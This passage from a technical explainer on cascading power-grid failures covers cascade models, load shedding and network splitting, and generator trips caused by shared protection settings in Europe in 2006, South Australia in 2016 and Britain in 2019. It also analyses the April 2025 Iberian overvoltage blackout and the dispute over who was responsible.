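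$$F_{\max}\approx F_{\text{old}}+2\,(F_{\text{new}}-F_{\text{old}})$$

A line that carries 60% of its limit and will settle at 85% can reach 110% before it settles. A calculation of settled flows would not show this overload.

One simulation used the layout of the Spanish grid, with 98 nodes and 175 lines, but made all lines equally strong and gave half the nodes equal generation and the other half equal demand. With line limits just high enough to avoid overloads in normal service, losing one particular line tripped 14 lines within seven seconds, while losing another tripped none. On average, an initial outage affected about six lines in the simulation, but only about one in a calculation of settled flows alone.

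The result was worse when the researchers matched the strength of each line to its normal flow, as a planner might to save money. With a limit that had kept the equal-strength version safe, 5% of initial outages led to the loss of 50 to 100 lines in the Spanish grid, because the other lines had no spare capacity for rerouted power.

Lines trip too readily in Schäfer's model, because a real relay usually waits. A brief peak would not trip a zone 3 relay with a delay of a second or two, though it could trip a zone 1 relay, as the power swing did on the long lines between Pennsylvania and New York in 2003. Yang's rule trips lines too slowly. If a line at 80% of its rating jumps to 120%, and its conductors take about 15 minutes to approach a new temperature, the program trips it after about nine minutes, whereas the zone 3 relays in Ohio took only seconds.

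### Disconnecting on purpose

Cutting load early can stop a cascade because it lowers the propagation rate for every later round. Suppose each trip causes 1.5 further trips on average, and shedding load would reduce that to 0.5. If operators shed load after two rounds of further trips, the expected total from one initial trip is 7. If they wait for five rounds, it is about 28. The same reasoning applies to the 1,500 MW of load that nobody shed around Cleveland and Akron in 2003.

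Removing a line can also help when it carries power towards a bottleneck. In the invented grid below, a power station sends 600 MW to a city through substations A and B. A bridge line joins the two substations, and each of the other four lines trips above 350 MW.

| Line | Relative impedance | Flow with the bridge closed | Flow with the bridge open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station to A | 1 | 400 MW | 300 MW |
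| A to city | 3 | 200 MW | 300 MW |
| Station to B | 3 | 200 MW | 300 MW |
| B to city | 1 | 400 MW | 300 MW |
| Bridge, A to B | 1 | 200 MW | none |

With the bridge closed, two lines are overloaded. If the line from the station to A trips, all 600 MW moves to the line from the station to B, which trips as well, and the city loses power. Opening the bridge first brings every line within its limit.

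An engineer might therefore install a relay that opens the bridge whenever it carries more than 150 MW. But if the lines from the station to B and from A to the city are out for maintenance, and the city needs only 300 MW, all of its power crosses the bridge, and the relay blacks out the city although no line is overloaded. Measuring only the flow on the bridge is not enough to distinguish the two cases. The San Onofre separation scheme had a similar problem in 2011 because it measured only the current on five lines.

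Splitting a network involves the same tradeoff on a larger scale. In the CASCADE model, the propagation rate halves if trips in one half no longer affect the other. But the split also cuts off the power that crossed the boundary, which the importing half has to replace. If splitting a 1,000-component grid raises every load in the importing half by 2% of the load range, about 10 of that half's 500 components trip at once.

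- If the rate before the split was 1.6, a single trip had a 64% chance of growing until it took down the whole grid. After the split, the importing half can expect about 50 trips, so the split is worthwhile.
- If the rate was 0.8, a single trip would have led to about 5 in total. The split leads to about 17, so it makes the outage worse.

A split also makes an existing shortage of generation proportionally larger. A grid with 40,000 MW of generating capacity that loses 2,000 MW has a deficit of 5%. If the loss is within a 10,000 MW island, the deficit is 20% and the frequency falls four times as fast, at 1.5 Hz per second with an inertia constant of 4 seconds.

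Researchers are trying to automate such decisions. *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to choose an action at each stage of a simulated cascade. The simulator balances any islands, calculates the flows, applies the chosen action and calculates them again. The program's training will not include any trips that the simulator leaves out.

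### Relay settings, voltage and timing

Many cascade models use the DC approximation, which treats voltage as normal everywhere and ignores line losses. This reduces computation enough to simulate a continental grid, but it omits reactive power and voltage collapse.

| Model | What trips a component | Voltage | Timing of trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASCADE | Load above a limit | Absent | Order of rounds only |
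| OPA | Overload, with a certain probability | Normal everywhere | Order of steps only |
| Yang and colleagues | Conductor too hot | Normal everywhere | Heating time |
| Schäfer and colleagues | Flow above a limit at any instant | Constant | Swings, but no relay delay |

A DC simulation would have represented Sammis-Star only as a line above its rating, because it leaves out the low voltage that helped trip the relay. It could not have reproduced the loss of southern Idaho in July 1996, which began with low voltage.

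Newer models fill some of these gaps. Huang and Qi added wind turbines that trip when voltage leaves its permitted range, along with load shedding at low voltage, and tested the model on a standard network with 30% and 50% wind power. *Nodal Braess's Paradox and Inertia Destabilization with Dynamic Node and Line Failures* (2026) extends Schäfer's approach by letting nodes as well as lines trip during the swings. Its trip rules are still simplified and, according to the paper, do not fully represent real protection.

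Adding detail to a model also adds uncertainty, because many relays are close to acting at the same moment in a fast cascade, and a small difference in timing can change which one trips first and what happens next. *Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems* (2025) simulates each disturbance with two sets of protection systems to check whether the sequence of trips could differ. If it could, the program runs many more simulations with random relay parameters. Otherwise it accepts the first result, which saves a great deal of computing.

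*The Iberian Blackout* (2025), a response to the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, gives the clearest measurement of what the relays themselves contribute. It simulates power plants that hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power and have relays that trip them when voltage is too high. Each trip removes some of that absorption, so voltage rises further. The table gives the number of plants that tripped in the worst predicted event for each of three test grids, with one change at a time:

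| Change | 39-bus test grid | Northeast US test grid | Great Britain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overvoltage relays as set | 11 | 4 | 17 |
| No overvoltage relays (plants that pass the limit) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment replaces the lost absorption | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Plants adjust reactive power to control voltage | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Of the 32 trips in the three grids, 26 happened only because earlier trips had removed absorption. A fourth test grid had no trips under any of the changes. Removing the relays would still be a bad remedy, because plants that pass the limit would stay at a voltage that could damage them. The last two changes keep the protection and make each trip less harmful to the other plants.

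A relay delay of 0.2 seconds cut the trips in the British model from 17 to 6 but had little effect elsewhere. A delay helps only if something lowers the voltage before the delay ends. *The Race between Protection and Control* (2026) uses relays that trip at 110% of normal voltage and compares delays of up to one second with the response times of equipment that can absorb reactive power quickly. The test grids were designed to start very close to their voltage limits, so the results can show how much time such equipment has to act, but not how often a real grid would need it.

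## 2006 to 2019: generators that disconnected together

In the blackouts of 2003 and 2012, line trips spread the failure, and most of the generators that tripped did so later. As wind and solar power grew, generator trips could also spread a failure. Planners who apply the N-1 criterion have no reason to study a 30-kilowatt solar unit, but 300,000 of them produce 9,000 MW. If each had an independent 1% chance of dropping out in a given hour, the grid would lose about 90 MW, give or take 5 MW. If all of them are set to disconnect at the same grid frequency, it loses either nothing or 9,000 MW.

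Official inquiries into three disturbances found generators tripping in groups because they shared a setting or a type of protection:

| | Europe, 4 November 2006 | South Australia, 28 September 2016 | Great Britain, 9 August 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Overloaded lines tripped and split the grid | Storm brought down three main lines | Lightning, then the loss of two large power plants |
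| Shared protection | Low-frequency limit of 49.5 Hz | Limit on the number of voltage dips | Relays that respond to sudden changes in frequency or timing |
| Generation lost | 10,909 MW in the west, mostly small units | 445 MW (early count) | About 500 MW of small units (estimate) |
| Customers cut off | More than 15 million households | The whole state, about 850,000 customers | More than 1 million |

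### Europe, 4 November 2006

The grid operator E.ON Netz switched off a double 380 kV line so that a German shipyard could move a new cruise ship down the river Ems. According to the *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* by UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's grid operators, E.ON Netz brought the switch-off forward by three hours, told neighbouring operators late, and judged without a calculation that the grid would still meet the N-1 criterion.

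Much of the power moved to a line between Landesbergen and Wehrendorf. E.ON Netz's relay at Landesbergen would trip at 3,000 amperes, but the relay at Wehrendorf, owned by the neighbouring operator RWE, would trip at 2,100, only 105% of what the line could carry continuously. E.ON Netz's dispatchers did not take the lower limit into account. At 10:10 p.m. they joined two sections of the Landesbergen substation, expecting to reduce the current by about 80 amperes. According to later simulations, it rose by 67. The line tripped two seconds later, and within another 16 seconds a cascade of line trips had split the continental grid into three areas.

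The western area, from Portugal to western Germany, was short by 8,940 MW, nearly 5% of its load. Its frequency fell to about 49 Hz in eight seconds. Large power stations had to stay connected down to 47.5 Hz, but wind farms and small heat-and-power plants on local networks usually had to stay connected only down to 49.5 Hz. About 60% of the wind power running in the west tripped just after the frequency dropped. Only one large unit on the transmission grid tripped, a Spanish unit of about 700 MW.

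Load shedding of about 17,000 MW stopped the fall in frequency. UCTE attributed about 9,000 MW of this to the split and the rest, nearly half of the total, to the generators that had tripped. The frequency returned to normal within about 20 minutes.

The share of load shed ranged from 3% in the Netherlands to 19% in Portugal, partly because the frequency stopped falling so close to 49 Hz, where shedding normally started. The relays' measuring errors ranged from 0.005 to 0.15 Hz, so some shed load and others did not.

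The north-eastern area had the opposite problem, a surplus of more than 10,000 MW, and its frequency reached 51.4 Hz. About 6,200 MW of wind power tripped on high frequency, which helped bring the frequency down to 50.3 Hz. But the turbines reconnected automatically as soon as voltage and frequency were back within their limits, and the grid operators could not control them. From 10:13 the frequency climbed again, while power stations in Poland and the Czech Republic cut their output to make room for the returning wind power. The resulting flows loaded one Polish line to 120% of its limit and a Czech line to 140%. In UCTE's assessment, the area was in real danger of splitting again until operators reconnected it to the west at 10:47.

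The same kind of trip made the shortage worse in the west and relieved the surplus in the north-east. A relay whose frequency limits are too narrow disconnects its generator in both cases, even though the grid may still need the generator at 49.5 Hz. UCTE recommended that units on local networks, including those already in service, meet the same frequency and voltage requirements as units on the transmission grid. It also wanted grid operators to have control over generators' output.

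### The 50.2 Hz problem

Germany's connection rules had a similar weakness. Döring, of the consulting firm Ecofys, traces it to requirements introduced in 2005 and 2006 that generators on the low-voltage network switch off immediately if the frequency rose to 50.2 Hz. Solar power was negligible then, but by mid-2012 Germany had about 31,000 MW of it, some 70% on the low-voltage network.

The German economics ministry (BMWi) estimated in *Grid-related ancillary services* that around 9,000 MW of solar capacity could shut down at once, compared with a European reserve of 3,000 MW. Döring gave a worst case of 14,000 MW. The frequency in Germany had already reached 50.2 Hz during the Italian blackout of 2003 and again in November 2006, when the sun had set and there were far fewer panels.

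Suppose a fault leaves the grid with a surplus of 3,000 MW and pushes the frequency to 50.2 Hz. If 9,000 MW of solar power then trips at its shared 50.2 Hz setting, the surplus becomes a shortage of 6,000 MW and the frequency falls. If it falls to 49.5 Hz, the other small generators reach their own shared limit. The ministry estimated that plants with 27,000 MW of installed capacity would shut down at that point, which would make the shortage severe.

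In July 2012, Germany required a retrofit of solar inverters, the electronic units that connect solar panels to the grid, through the *Verordnung zur Gewährleistung der technischen Sicherheit und Systemstabilität des Elektrizitätsversorgungsnetzes* (2012). The preferred fix was to make each inverter reduce its output gradually as the frequency rises. If this required replacing the inverter, the installer could instead set a fixed cut-off frequency, one of sixteen values between 50.25 and 51.00 Hz. The grid operators had to spread these values evenly over the affected capacity.

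In the example above, each of the sixteen steps would disconnect about 560 MW. By 50.50 Hz, six steps would have disconnected some 3,400 MW, enough to eliminate the surplus, and the remaining panels would stay on. The ordinance also addressed the uncontrolled reconnection of 2006. An inverter with a fixed cut-off could reconnect only when the frequency had fallen back to that cut-off, and after at least 30 seconds.

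Changing a setting in hundreds of thousands of solar installations took years. *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), by FNN, the network technology forum of Germany's electrical engineering association, counted 315,000 units that needed work. Döring later put the figure at about 400,000. Most had no remote access and needed a visit, and FNN estimated that technicians could handle 8,500 to 11,000 units a month. Installers had retrofitted 200,000 by August 2014, according to pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014), which attributed delays to the number of companies involved.

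The government then extended the ordinance to some 21,000 wind, biomass, hydroelectric and heat-and-power plants to deal with the 49.5 Hz limit. Ecofys found that some small plants with possibly critical settings remained after both programmes. Since 2018, new solar inverters across Europe have had to reduce their output gradually, according to Clean Energy Wire.

### South Australia, 28 September 2016

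A setting shared by many generators is harder to correct if the grid operator does not know about it. In September 2016 a storm with winds of up to 260 km/h brought down three main transmission lines in South Australia, as SBS's *SA's blackout* describes. Short circuits caused six brief voltage dips within about two minutes. The state's wind turbines could stay connected through a single dip, but the software in many of them counted the dips and cut the turbine's output when the count passed a preset limit. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which ran the grid, did not know about this limit.

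The state's energy minister gave the early figures to the Parliament of South Australia (2016). Nine of the 13 operating wind farms suddenly lost 445 MW, which the Heywood interconnector, a line to neighbouring Victoria, had to replace at once. When the two grids began to lose synchronism, a relay disconnected the line to prevent damage, and South Australia lost another 900 MW. The frequency in the isolated grid then fell too fast for load shedding to prevent a statewide blackout.

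The case against the turbines' limit is much stronger than the case against the interconnector's relay, which responded to a real danger. AEMO's modelling indicated that the state would have stayed connected to Victoria if the wind farms had kept running, according to Sustainability Matters' *AEMO releases final SA blackout report* (2017). The minister stressed that the variability of wind was not a material factor, because the turbines had plenty of wind when their protection reduced their output.

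AGL, which owned several of the wind farms, replied that they had performed as designed and to the required performance standards, and that all its active turbines had ridden through at least three of the faults. Even if this is right, it doesn't answer AEMO's main point. An operator planning for a storm has to know how many faults the turbines will withstand, and a test with a single dip doesn't show that.

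### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

Small generators in Great Britain also shared another kind of protection, the loss-of-mains relay, which disconnects a generator when its local network separates from the main grid. A generator that keeps running after a separation can endanger repair crews, and it may be out of step when the network reconnects. The relay usually gets no signal from the distant breaker, so it infers the separation from changes in the electricity supply. A vector-shift relay trips on a sudden jump in the timing of the voltage wave, and a rate-of-change relay trips when the frequency changes too quickly. Networks' *What can we learn from August 9th?* explains that a short circuit elsewhere on the grid can set off vector-shift relays, and a large loss of generation can set off rate-of-change relays.

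At 4:52 p.m. on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line in Cambridgeshire, and the line's relays cleared the fault in under 0.1 seconds. Within seconds, the Hornsea offshore wind farm and the Little Barford gas plant began losing output. Hornsea lost 737 MW and Little Barford 641 MW, a combined 1,378 MW according to the system operator, National Grid ESO (2020). It estimated that small generators lost about 500 MW more. It attributed about 150 MW of that to vector shift protection, which it considered normal for a lightning strike.

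Many of the rate-of-change relays had a limit of 0.125 Hz per second. On a grid whose rotors store 200,000 megawatt-seconds of energy, a sudden loss of 1,000 MW would initially make frequency fall that fast. Reaching the newer British limit of 1 Hz per second would take a loss of 8,000 MW. As wind and solar plants replace generators that have heavy rotors, the grid stores less of this energy, so a smaller loss can trip a relay at the same setting.

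It remains uncertain how much the small generators contributed, because local network companies did not monitor most of them in detail. Ofgem, the regulator, examined the losses and the conduct of the companies involved in its *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020). According to Utility Week, Ofgem found that more than 1,000 MW of small generation had disconnected, a significant part of it because of overly sensitive loss-of-mains relays. Some owners may also have broken rules that required them to adjust their relays. The small units were not the whole cause, though, because the loss of the two large plants alone exceeded the grid's 1,000 MW of reserve.

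Relays then shed about 5% of demand to protect the other 95%, according to The Independent. The frequency was back near 50 Hz within ten minutes, and the disconnected customers had power again within 45.

Some trains run by Govia Thameslink Railway, a commuter operator around London, had protection that shut them down when the frequency of their supply fell below 49 Hz. This was a shared setting on the demand side of the grid. Drivers could restart some of the trains, but others blocked the line until a technician came, so the shutdown lasted far longer than the low frequency. *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019?*, from the British energy research centre UKERC, found that rail services seemed to take much longer to recover than the power supply.

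### Ride-through requirements

The main remedy is to require equipment to stay connected through specified disturbances, which engineers call ride-through. A frequency requirement can be a simple band. The extended German ordinance, for example, bars the plants it covers from disconnecting automatically between 47.5 and 50.2 Hz. A voltage requirement also has to specify duration, because equipment that can withstand a deep dip for a tenth of a second may not withstand it for ten seconds.

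NERC's PRC-024 standard for generator relays in North America uses a four-step curve for low voltage. The curve gives the voltage where the plant joins the grid, as a share of normal. The last column applies the curve to an invented disturbance.

| Voltage below | A relay may trip the generator after | Time below this level in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.15 seconds | 0.10 seconds |
| 65% | 0.30 seconds | 0.25 seconds |
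| 75% | 2.0 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| 90% | 3.0 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

In the example, a nearby short circuit pulls the voltage down to 30%. The line's relays clear the fault after 0.10 seconds, just before the first limit would allow the generator's relay to trip. The voltage jumps to 60% and stays there until 0.25 seconds, within the second limit. It then stays around 72% because motors that slowed during the fault are drawing heavy current. It rises to 85% at 1.5 seconds and to 95% at 2.5 seconds. The disturbance stays within all four limits, so the relay must leave the generator connected. If the voltage had stayed at 72% for longer than 2 seconds in total, the relay could have tripped the generator.

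The curve gives primary relays enough time to clear most faults, and it rules out instant trips at 90% voltage like those in 2003. But it describes only one disturbance at a time. The South Australian turbines could have met every step of the curve and still shut down after several dips, so a requirement also has to cover repeated faults.

### What staying connected costs

Limits on repeated dips usually have a physical reason. During a dip, a wind turbine cannot send out all its power, but the wind keeps driving the blades. Suppose a 3 MW turbine diverts its full output for half a second per dip into a resistor containing 100 kilograms of steel. Each dip heats the steel by about 30 °C, so six in quick succession heat it by about 180 °C. Disabling the counter risks damaging the turbine, but setting it too low disconnects the turbine when it could safely have kept supplying the grid. A larger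 resistor would reduce this conflict but cost more.

For solar inverters the cost is often much smaller, because the limit is set in software. Geibel, Arnold and Degner, in *Grid connection requirements and test procedures*, reported early indications that solar inverters could in general meet the new German requirements for supporting the grid. FNN estimated that the 50.2 Hz retrofit would cost €65 to €175 million, or about €200 to €560 for each of its 315,000 units. Owners did not pay for it, because network companies recovered the cost through network charges and the renewable energy levy, but an owner who refused to cooperate could lose the guaranteed price for solar power.

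The second German programme placed more of the burden on owners, who had to arrange the work themselves. It relaxed the requirement for plants that would otherwise have needed a new drive train, generator or power electronics. Such exemptions are reasonable as long as the exempted plants together produce less than the grid's reserve can replace.

In Britain, generator owners were responsible for adjusting their own relays, and the possible breaches found after August 2019 suggest that this arrangement did not work well enough. The government's energy emergencies committee, E3C, called for a review of how quickly an existing programme was replacing loss-of-mains protection and whether to widen it. The German and British programmes differed in too many ways to compare directly, but the British owners had the same weak incentive as generator owners had in 2003.

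Generators can still share settings under ride-through requirements, because every machine has to disconnect at some frequency. Most of the German plants now have the same lower limit, 47.5 Hz. UCTE's rules started load shedding at 49 Hz and placed the last step no lower than 47.5 Hz, so the relays should finish shedding load before the plants begin to trip.

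## 2024 to 2026: voltage trips in Spain and Portugal and at data centres

The German and British retrofits dealt with generators that tripped on frequency. On 28 April 2025 generators in Spain tripped because the voltage was too high, and within about 90 seconds mainland Spain and Portugal had no power. More than 50 million people lost electricity, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and up to 16 in parts of Spain. A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators, led by two people from unaffected grids, published a 472-page report on the blackout on 20 March 2026. ENTSO-E's presentation of the findings, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describes the blackout as the first in Europe to result from overvoltage.

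Large groups of data centres in northern Virginia also disconnected from the grid in July 2024, February 2025 and July 2026. Their own protection systems tripped after short circuits that the grid's relays had cleared correctly.

### How a voltage rise spreads from plant to plant

Voltage rises where a grid produces more reactive power than its equipment absorbs. Transmission lines do both. Their wires act as a long capacitor, which produces reactive power at a nearly constant rate, while the current in them creates a magnetic field, which absorbs more reactive power the more heavily the line is loaded. The net production of a line is roughly

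$$Q_{\text{net}} \approx BV^2 - X\frac{P^2}{V^2}$$

where *V* is the voltage, *P* the power that the line carries, *B* a constant for its capacitance and *X* its reactance, the magnetic part of its impedance. For a typical 100-kilometre line at 400 kV, the first term is about 64 megavars (Mvar, the unit of reactive power) and *X* is about 30 ohms. At 1,000 MW the line absorbs 124 Mvar more than it produces. At 600 MW the two nearly cancel, and at 300 MW the line is a net source of 47 Mvar.

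Spain's 400 kV lines often carry little power because solar plants supply the regions around them, which EPRI (2025), a research institute of the US electricity industry, gave as one reason for the country's frequent high voltages. Conventional power stations can absorb the surplus by adjusting the current in their rotors. Operators can also connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed some as well, but at a fixed power factor, which means in constant proportion to their output. At a power factor of 0.98 the proportion is

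$$Q = P\tan(\arccos 0.98) \approx 0.20\,P$$

A plant that cuts its output by 100 MW then absorbs 20 Mvar less, even if the voltage is already too high. If it trips, it absorbs nothing. The lost absorption *ΔQ* raises the voltage nearby by about

$$\Delta V \approx V\,\frac{\Delta Q}{S_{\text{sc}}}$$

where *S*sc is the short-circuit power, a measure of how firmly the rest of the grid holds the voltage at that point.

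Suppose four plants in one area each absorb 165 Mvar, the short-circuit power is 8,000 MVA and the voltage is 418 kV. The plants' overvoltage relays trip at 418, 425, 432 and 440 kV. The first plant trips, and the loss of its 165 Mvar of absorption raises the voltage by about 8 kV to 426 kV. That trips the second plant, which raises the voltage to 434 kV and trips the third. The voltage then rises to about 443 kV, and the fourth plant trips too. If the other three plants all had limits of 440 kV, the cascade would stop after the first trip. It would also stop if some device absorbed another 165 Mvar before the second relay acted.

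### The half hour before the cascade

Power flows across the European grid oscillated twice that day. From 12:03 to 12:08 they swung 0.63 times a second, and the panel traced this to a converter in southern Spain. From 12:19 to 12:22 they swung once every five seconds, as generators in Spain and Portugal moved against those in the rest of the continent. Operators in Spain and France damped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines that had been out of service. Both measures raise the voltage, since lower exports reduce the load on the lines and each reconnected line adds capacitance.

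The voltage had also dipped during the oscillations, so operators had disconnected some of the shunt reactors. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactor capacity was in service. Operators had to connect the rest by hand and needed time to decide which reactors to use. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, mainly on reactors and lines.

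The grid was still within its limits. The oscillations had subsided, and the voltage was below 420 kV. According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, the grid operators' calculations showed that the grid met the N-1 criterion. Those calculations do not test whether losing one component would trip the overvoltage relays of neighbouring plants.

### From 12:32:00 to the blackout

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* sets out the panel's sequence in detail:

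| Time | What happened | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduced their output | about 500 MW |
| Same period | Small wind and solar units reduced output or disconnected | 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada tripped on overvoltage and cut off the plants behind it | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnected | 727 MW |
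| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnected | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France tripped | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France tripped | |

Three groups of trips accounted for some 2,010 MW of the more than 2,500 MW that Spain is usually said to have lost in about 78 seconds. The other 500 MW was the initial reduction, in which plants stayed connected but produced less. Such reductions can follow a change in the market schedule or a fall in prices. The rules of the time permitted them, but this one, at a power factor of 0.98, also reduced the plants' absorption of reactive power by about 100 Mvar.

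The Granada transformer trip disconnected plants that were producing 355 MW and absorbing 165 Mvar, according to the panel's figures in *The Iberian Blackout*. *Incidente 28 abril 2025* (2025), a presentation by the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, attributes the loss of another 165 Mvar of absorption to the first Badajoz trip.

Small solar units made matters worse. The flow from the transmission grid to local networks rose by about 317 MW before the Granada trip, partly because rooftop units had disconnected on overvoltage and their owners' homes drew power from the grid instead. Nobody could monitor these units individually, so the panel relied on data from two inverter manufacturers to establish that they tripped as the voltage rose.

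According to *The Iberian Blackout*, the panel judged manual control too slow for the final 38 seconds and concluded that only equipment that regulates voltage automatically could have limited the rise. That means conventional generators, some direct-current links and STATCOMs (electronic devices that absorb or supply reactive power within a fraction of a second).

Frequency fell only after the generators had begun to trip. The lost output disturbed the balance that keeps generators in step across a long connection, and the Iberian generators fell out of step with the rest of Europe. When the panel simulated the event with more inertia, they still fell out of step.

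The relays on the lines to France worked as intended, detecting that the two sides were out of step and opening the connection. ENTSO-E found no significant disturbance in the rest of Europe, apart from a brief loss of power in a small area of southern France. Engineers therefore had a live grid from which to restart Spain. Attempts to restart several regions, including Galicia and Andalucía, from their own power stations failed, so crews re-energised them from neighbouring areas.

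### Trips within the limits and trips below them

Spanish rules allowed the 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, while the limit in Portugal and most of Europe is 420 kV. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. Some plants could therefore lawfully trip at the highest voltage the rules allowed on the grid, and the others 5 kV above it. In the example above, a single plant's trip raised the voltage by 8 kV.

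Many plants tripped earlier than even these rules allowed. The panel found that many protection settings either diverged from the requirements or were lawful but did not suit the grid's needs. According to Digital Substation, at least ten trips broke the applicable requirements. The individual events differ a good deal:

| What disconnected | Voltage on the 400 kV grid | How it compares with the rules |
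|---|---|---|
| Plants near Granada | 417.9 kV | Within the grid's normal range, and far below the level at which a plant could disconnect |
| First Badajoz substation | 435.4 kV | At or just below the limit, depending on the plant's age |
| Later trips in five provinces | Rising above 435 kV | Some plants could trip lawfully, others had limits that were too low or no time delay |
| Rooftop solar units | Often within the normal range | No adequate duty to ride through high voltage |

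Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* cautions that the Badajoz measurement may already include the effect of the trip, so it does not show whether the relay acted too soon.

The Granada relay acted on overvoltage even though the 400 kV grid was within its normal range. The transformer connected that grid to a 220 kV network, where the voltage depends on the transformer's ratio, which a slow mechanism adjusts. Suppose the ratio was set to give 230 kV when the upper side was at 395 kV. If the upper side rises to 418 kV before the mechanism moves, the lower side reaches about 243 kV, more than 10% above its nominal value. EPRI describes this pattern at the collector substations through which many Spanish renewable plants connect, where a fast rise at 400 kV caused overvoltage at 220 kV and the relays disconnected the plants.

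A relay in that position protects equipment, but many of the plants behind a collector substation may tolerate more voltage than the relay allows. The substation's owner can then disconnect hundreds of megawatts to protect one transformer. The panel therefore recommended that grid operators match the settings of these shared transformers to the highest capability of the plants connected below them.

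Some of the relays also acted instantly. A delay of a second or two would have kept plants from tripping during short spikes, but probably not during this event, when the voltage stayed more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, according to the section of the final report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026).

### Why load shedding did not stop it

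Spain and Portugal had automatic load shedding, and the panel found that it worked as designed. It responds to low frequency, and the frequency did not start to fall substantially until about 12:33:19, some 22 seconds after the Granada trip. By then so many plants had disconnected that the rest could not keep the grid synchronised with the rest of Europe. As in southern Idaho in July 1996, the cause was abnormal voltage, which frequency relays do not measure, although this time the voltage was too high rather than too low.

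Cutting load can also raise the voltage. Customers absorb reactive power, so shedding 1,000 MW of load at a power factor of 0.98 removes about 200 Mvar of absorption. It also reduces the power flowing through the lines that supplied those customers. If ten of the 100-kilometre lines described earlier each drop from 600 to 300 MW, they add about 500 Mvar to the surplus, three times the absorption that the Granada trip removed. In New York in 1977, load shedding raised the voltage so far that the largest remaining generator tripped.

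The same effect very probably occurred in Spain, where the defence plan cut off pumps at hydroelectric plants as well as ordinary customers. The panel included the loss of absorption by loads in its chain of causes, and EPRI warns that load shedding on low frequency can worsen overvoltage. Overvoltage was already widespread before the first customers lost power, so this effect did not start the cascade. It is harder to say how much it added, because generators were tripping in the same seconds.

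Solar power on local networks weakened the scheme further. A relay that cuts off a feeder with 10 MW of demand and 7 MW of rooftop solar reduces the shortage by only 3 MW. If the feeder has 12 MW of solar at midday, cutting it off increases the shortage by 2 MW. The panel recommended relays that do not trip a feeder while it is sending power into the grid.

More reactive power reserves would have helped much more, and the panel's simulations indicated that they could have prevented the cascade. Inadequate voltage control was therefore the central cause, and most of the argument since has been about who was responsible for controlling voltage.

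### Whose job it was to control the voltage

Red Eléctrica (2025) concluded in its June report that a series of circumstances far beyond what the N-1 criterion covers had led to an overvoltage problem. It wanted all kinds of generators to provide dynamic voltage control. After the European panel reported, Red Eléctrica (2026) said in the headline of a press release that it "did not fail". It listed the root causes as the two oscillations, incorrect disconnections of generation, and generators' failure to control voltage as the rules required.

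The panel did find that several large conventional plants had missed a requirement to keep their reactive output in line with a reference value at least 75% of the time. But the rules did not specify how quickly a plant had to react, and owners faced no financial penalty for missing the target.

The generating companies point to the operator's planning. Iberdrola and Endesa, two of Spain's largest electricity companies, paid for EPRI's 2026 review. According to that review, fewer voltage-controlling units were scheduled on 28 April than on any earlier day of 2025. One unit had dropped out the night before, and nobody had replaced it. EPRI disclaims any judgement about fault, but the two companies supplied some of its data, so its emphasis deserves some caution. The number of scheduled units is on record, though, and others can check it.

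The Spanish government's inquiry, which also reported in June 2025, found a wider range of causes. Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain* lists them as insufficient capacity to control voltage, oscillations that made the voltage hard to stabilise, and "apparently improper" disconnections of power plants. The inquiry ruled out a cyberattack. Strategic Energy reported that Sara Aagesen, the minister responsible, said some plants had disconnected before the voltage reached the legal limits and others through their own automatic protection.

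Renewable plant owners complained that their plants could control voltage but the rules did not let them, according to Strategic Energy (2025). EPRI's 2025 presentation notes that Spain had required this capability for many years without using it. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* adds that Red Eléctrica had identified this gap before the blackout and was waiting for regulators to act.

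These accounts are more compatible than the press releases suggest. Suppose a grid needs 1,000 Mvar of absorption that responds to voltage, and each large unit should provide 100. If the operator schedules ten units and each provides only 70, the grid is 300 Mvar short. Full delivery, scheduling fifteen units, or letting renewable plants contribute would each close the gap, so each party can truthfully say that the others could have prevented the shortage.

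Red Eléctrica goes too far in treating the panel's report as an exoneration. ENTSO-E states that the report leaves liability to national authorities, so the absence of a finding against Red Eléctrica proves little. One of the company's experts also sat on the panel. pv magazine reads the report as dividing responsibility among the operator, conventional and renewable plants, and the regulations. It lists among the operator's shortcomings that it could not see in real time the difference between the reactive power generators should have provided and what they did provide.

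### Earlier signs, and the new settings

Overvoltage relays had been tripping in Spain before the blackout. Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren, engineers at Comillas university in Madrid, report that on 22 April 2025, six days earlier, voltages were abnormal, overvoltage protection disconnected ten substations of the rail operator Adif, and a refinery in Cartagena lost its connection. EPRI regards such disconnections in ordinary operation as symptoms of a grid-wide problem with voltage control.

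The panel asked grid operators to investigate every unexpected generator trip, including harmless ones. These trips would be useful evidence, because a relay with too low a voltage limit may trip its generator many times in ordinary service, each time causing a small loss that the reserves can cover. The corroded relay connector in Oregon, by contrast, stayed hidden until a fault exposed it in July 1996.

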